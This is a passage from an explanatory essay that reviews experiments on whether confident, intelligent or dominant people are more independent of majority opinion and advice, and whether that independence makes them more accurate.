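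The fourth experiment also suggests that confidence in one's own ability is not the whole explanation. Someone who tells Sarah to watch the dots isn't claiming to be a better judge than 20 other people, and has no reason to think that Sarah is. Confident participants may have found the task easy and assumed that anyone could do it. They may also have underestimated how much more accurate a majority is than its members, just as many people wrongly believe that averaging two estimates brings no benefit.

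Yonah and Kessler call the preference for the dots a form of overconfidence, but their figures don't clearly support that description. Excluding the second experiment, people who chose the dots had an average confidence of about 71 percent and were right 67 percent of the time. Those who chose the group had an average confidence of about 59 percent and were right 70 percent of the time. If the ratings are taken at face value, the people who chose the group misjudged themselves more, and their modesty happened to lead them to the better choice. But the ratings may not reflect people's confidence exactly. A pure guess is right half the time, and some people may have rated a guess as 0 instead of 50.

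Some participants may also have chosen the dots out of enjoyment or pride. Watching dots is probably more fun than reading a bar chart, and one participant wanted any success or failure to be "because I chose the outcome". Yonah and Kessler could not rule out that some participants suspected a trick on the paid question. But boredom and suspicion do not easily explain why the people who chose the dots were already more confident during practice. In the first experiment, these people did not differ clearly from the others in narcissism, enjoyment of thinking or trust in intuition.

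### Women, men and confidence

On average, women conform more than men in experiments. *Sex differences in confidence influence patterns of conformity* (Cross, Brown and colleagues, 2017) tested whether confidence explains this by giving 168 people one of two tasks. One was to decide whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles, which people commonly expect men to do better. The other was to check whether a set of letters had been shifted correctly along the alphabet. Participants rated their confidence in their answers from 1 to 7, saw the answers of 4, 8 or 12 other people, and could then change their own.

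| | Object task: men | Object task: women | Letter task: men | Letter task: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 71% | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Average confidence | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Switched when the majority disagreed | 22% | 27% | 47% | 47% |

In the object task, women switched slightly more often than men, but sex made no further difference once the statistical model accounted for confidence. In the letter task, neither confidence nor switching clearly differed between women and men. These results fit a 1975 study that Cross and colleagues cite, in which women conformed more on topics such as fishing and men conformed more on topics such as knitting. A general tendency among women to agree with others can't easily explain these results.

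Cross and colleagues also conclude that confidence mattered separately from accuracy. This conclusion is less secure, because their model accounts only for whether each answer was right, not for how skilled the person was. Suppose people either know the answer or guess. Someone who is right 63 percent of the time then knows the answer to 26 percent of the questions, and 41 percent of her correct answers come from knowledge. For someone who is right 71 percent of the time, that share is 59 percent. The more accurate person should therefore be more confident even when both are right, so some of the difference in confidence may reflect skill.

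Men and women both copied too little. Always following the majority would have earned the maximum bonus, but participants switched less than half the time when the majority disagreed with them. They couldn't be sure that the majority was always right, though, since the experimenters had told them that some of the answers were made up.

### Does changing confidence change independence?

Confident people may differ from others in ways that researchers haven't measured, such as stubbornness, so showing that confidence causes independence requires an experiment that changes people's confidence.

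One method is to make the task harder. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, had 203 people in the United States estimate how many animals were in a picture, see another person's estimate and confidence rating, and then revise their own estimate. The researchers covered part of the picture in half of the rounds. Participants moved about 5 percentage points less of the way towards the other person's estimate when they could see the whole picture. But covering the picture lowers accuracy as well as confidence, so moving further was sensible and fits either hypothesis. Wang and Du's finding in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* that people were less confident and took more advice on difficult tasks also fits either hypothesis.

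A better method is to change what people think they know without changing what they actually know. Stone, Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Thinking without knowing*, tried this with blackjack. They first gave 118 students 40 questions about the best move. The students were 80 percent confident on average but right only 62 percent of the time. The students later played 20 hands, during which they could consult a sheet of hints that would have improved their play. Among students with equal knowledge, the more confident ones used the hints less, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

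In a second study, with 115 students, Stone and colleagues tried to raise or lower confidence. One group received a graph of the odds of going over 21 and of other outcomes, which looked useful but was hard to apply. The other group saw how often their answers had been right at each level of confidence, and most learned that they had been too sure. Everyone then played on a computer that recorded when they opened the hints. Stone and colleagues conclude from the two studies that greater confidence without greater knowledge led people to use the hints less and bet more.

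This is evidence that confidence causes people to ignore help. But the students in the second study had just received different kinds of information, and someone who learns that she has been overconfident has a good reason to read the hints. The experimenters' hints were also expert rules, which people may treat differently from the opinions of fellow students.

*Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* may offer a cleaner way to change confidence. In its experiments, giving participants mostly positive or mostly negative feedback on their answers had a large effect on how well they thought they had done but none on how well they actually did. Offering people others' answers after such feedback would be a strong test of the confidence hypothesis. According to *Confidence Modulates the Conformity Behavior of the Investors*, people relied more on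 others in several earlier experiments that reduced their confidence.

People who are unsure of themselves can still use others' opinions badly. In Gradassi and colleagues' study, when participants were unsure of their own estimate, they moved 12 percentage points further towards a confident person's estimate than towards an unsure person's. When they were sure, the difference was only 5 points. Unsure participants who saw a confident person's estimate moved halfway towards it on average, which is a good rule if the other person is equally accurate. But nobody told them how accurate that person was, so a confident person who was badly wrong would have influenced them just as much.

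Correcting people's beliefs about their ability may not be enough to make them use advice well. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* discounted advice even when they knew how they compared with the adviser. How much accuracy each person lost depended on how well their confidence matched their performance. The "overconfidence" in Angrisani and colleagues' model of the urn game is mainly distrust of how other people interpret their own evidence, which someone can have without thinking highly of themselves.

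### Intelligence and copying

Competence here means accuracy at a particular task, which is different from general intelligence. A brilliant physicist may know less about pineapples than our farmer, and so may have more to learn from the village.

In line-judging experiments by Muthukrishna and colleagues, 74 participants picked the longest of two to six lines and could change their answer after seeing other people's. On average they changed between 10 and 30 percent of their answers, more when there were more lines. They also took an IQ test based on abstract patterns. Someone whose IQ was one standard deviation higher (about 15 points) changed roughly 4 percentage points fewer of their answers in the first experiment and 2 percentage points fewer in the second, which used only pairs of lines.

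Participants with higher IQs were more independent, but they were not clearly better at judging lines, either before or after seeing others' answers. The result is therefore weak evidence for the competence hypothesis, and these participants may have been more independent because they expected to do well. Franzen and Mader found no clear link between intelligence and holding out against a wrong majority.

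Muthukrishna and colleagues also measured how disproportionately people copied the majority. This conformist tendency was strongest among people with the lowest and highest IQ scores and weaker in between. The researchers suggest that people with high IQs use others' answers strategically, rarely changing their own but responding strongly to a clear majority when they do. If so, the strategy helped them little, since they hardly did better. The U-shape also depends on a small number of people at the two ends, and the researchers estimated each person's conformity from only 10 or 30 answers.

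### Choosing whom to copy

A person can also be independent by copying some people and not others. Vostroknutov, Polonio and Coricelli (2018), in *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning*, studied this with a game in which participants chose 200 times between two options whose chances of paying out kept changing. In half the rounds, they first saw what an earlier player had chosen, but not whether it had paid. That player had scored either high or low on the same kind of pattern test. Only some participants knew that player's score.

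The main experiment had 160 participants, who all knew their own test scores. Those with middling or high scores copied the high-scoring player more than the low-scoring one, even without knowing the player's score. Those with low scores did so only when they knew it. Learning that the player had a high score increased copying by about 10 percentage points among participants with low and middling scores, but had no clear effect on those with high scores. Participants with high scores who watched the high-scoring player chose the better option more often than people playing alone, whether or not they knew the player's score. Participants with low scores did so only when they knew it.

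Vostroknutov and colleagues argue that more intelligent participants judged the player by her pattern of choices. A player who keeps switching between options is probably unsure which is better. Participants with high scores copied her less when she had switched often, while the effect among those with low scores was not statistically significant. But the two estimated effects were nearly the same size (−0.66 and −0.55), so this is poor evidence that the groups differed.

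In a further experiment, 142 participants did not learn their own test scores. Low scorers now also copied the high-scoring player more than the low-scoring one, even though they did not know the player's score. Vostroknutov and colleagues suggest that people who don't know they have done badly on a test try harder to learn from someone else's choices. Confidence may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of intelligence. The experiments also used only two earlier players, who could have differed in more than their test scores.

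A larger study by Tiarn Burtenshaw and colleagues, which Hedrih (2026) reports in *Highly intelligent people are more likely to ditch old habits*, provides stronger evidence that intelligent people copy selectively. The researchers trained 570 people in Australia and Britain to open padlocks with a seven-digit code and to drive a taxi through a maze. Participants then chose between the solution they had practised and a new one, which could be better, equally good or worse. A better code needed fewer changes of button, and a better route was shorter or had fewer turns.

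More intelligent participants were more likely to switch, especially when the new solution was better. People high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, were also more likely to switch, but to solutions that were equally good or worse. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding the Individual Differences and Situational Factors that Guide Human Social Learning*, Burtenshaw (2021) therefore calls the effect of intelligence adaptive and that of openness maladaptive.

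These participants could compare the two solutions directly, so they didn't have to trust anybody. Our farmer can do the same with two ways of tying a sack, but not with two opinions about next year's prices. The choice also had no important consequences, since the prize in the padlock task was an obviously fake $3 coin. The study supports the view that intelligent people recognise a better solution when they see one, but it didn't test whether they are also better at judging when to believe a claim they can't check.

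Experience can make people less willing to switch without making their solution any better. In a second study, 90 students practised a solution one, three or six times, and the more they had practised it, the less likely they were to adopt a new one. A farmer who has used the same dose for twenty years may therefore keep using it partly out of habit, even though she believes she is relying on expertise.

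### People who say they value independence

People who value independence do not always behave independently. In *The social dominance paradox*, Cook, Den Ouden and colleagues (2014) compared socially dominant people, who influence others mainly by reasoning with them, with aggressively dominant people, who use threats, deceit and flattery. Both groups tend to describe themselves as self-sufficient.

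In the first experiment, 33 adults repeatedly chose between a blue and a green box. They also saw what they believed was the most popular choice of four earlier players, which was reliable at some times and misleading at others. The more socially dominant participants made more use of this information, while the more aggressively dominant ones made less use of it and chose correctly less often. Neither trait predicted how much people learned from their own results. When another 34 people believed the extra information came from simulated roulette wheels, neither trait made a difference.

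In a third experiment, 34 people could pay for private information or for information about others' choices. More socially dominant people put a higher value on private information, but not on information about others. Cook and colleagues call this a paradox, because such people pay for private information but learn from others during a difficult task.

The samples were small, and the result for social dominance in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance, although the researchers also report a replication. If the result holds, a reputation for independence is a poor guide to how much someone learns from others. The aggressively dominant participants did ignore others, but not because they were more competent.

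### Which claims about independent minds survive?

The best-supported claim is that confident people rely more on themselves even when they are no more skilled. Yonah and Kessler's experiment with random dots is especially strong evidence for this, and the blackjack experiment suggests that confidence causes this self-reliance and is not just a sign of something else. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond short laboratory tasks, because these experiments provide little evidence about people who have spent years working on a problem.

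Independent people are not better judges as a general rule, but they can be when skill differs a great deal and people know who has it. An experienced vet is right to trust her own diagnosis over those of five passers-by, and on such questions more competent people should also be more independent.

Intelligent people may change their answers slightly less often than others, but there is better evidence that they adopt good solutions more readily. This supports only a weaker version of the claim that intelligent people think for themselves. Someone who learns this way may look like a conformist or a rebel, depending on whether the majority has a good method.

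Independent thinkers can also seem more competent than they are because people remember the ones who were right. Suppose 100 farmers each reject a different majority opinion, and such majorities are right 90 percent of the time. Ten farmers will be right, and their villages may talk about them for years. The other 90 will lose part of a harvest, and few people will remember why.
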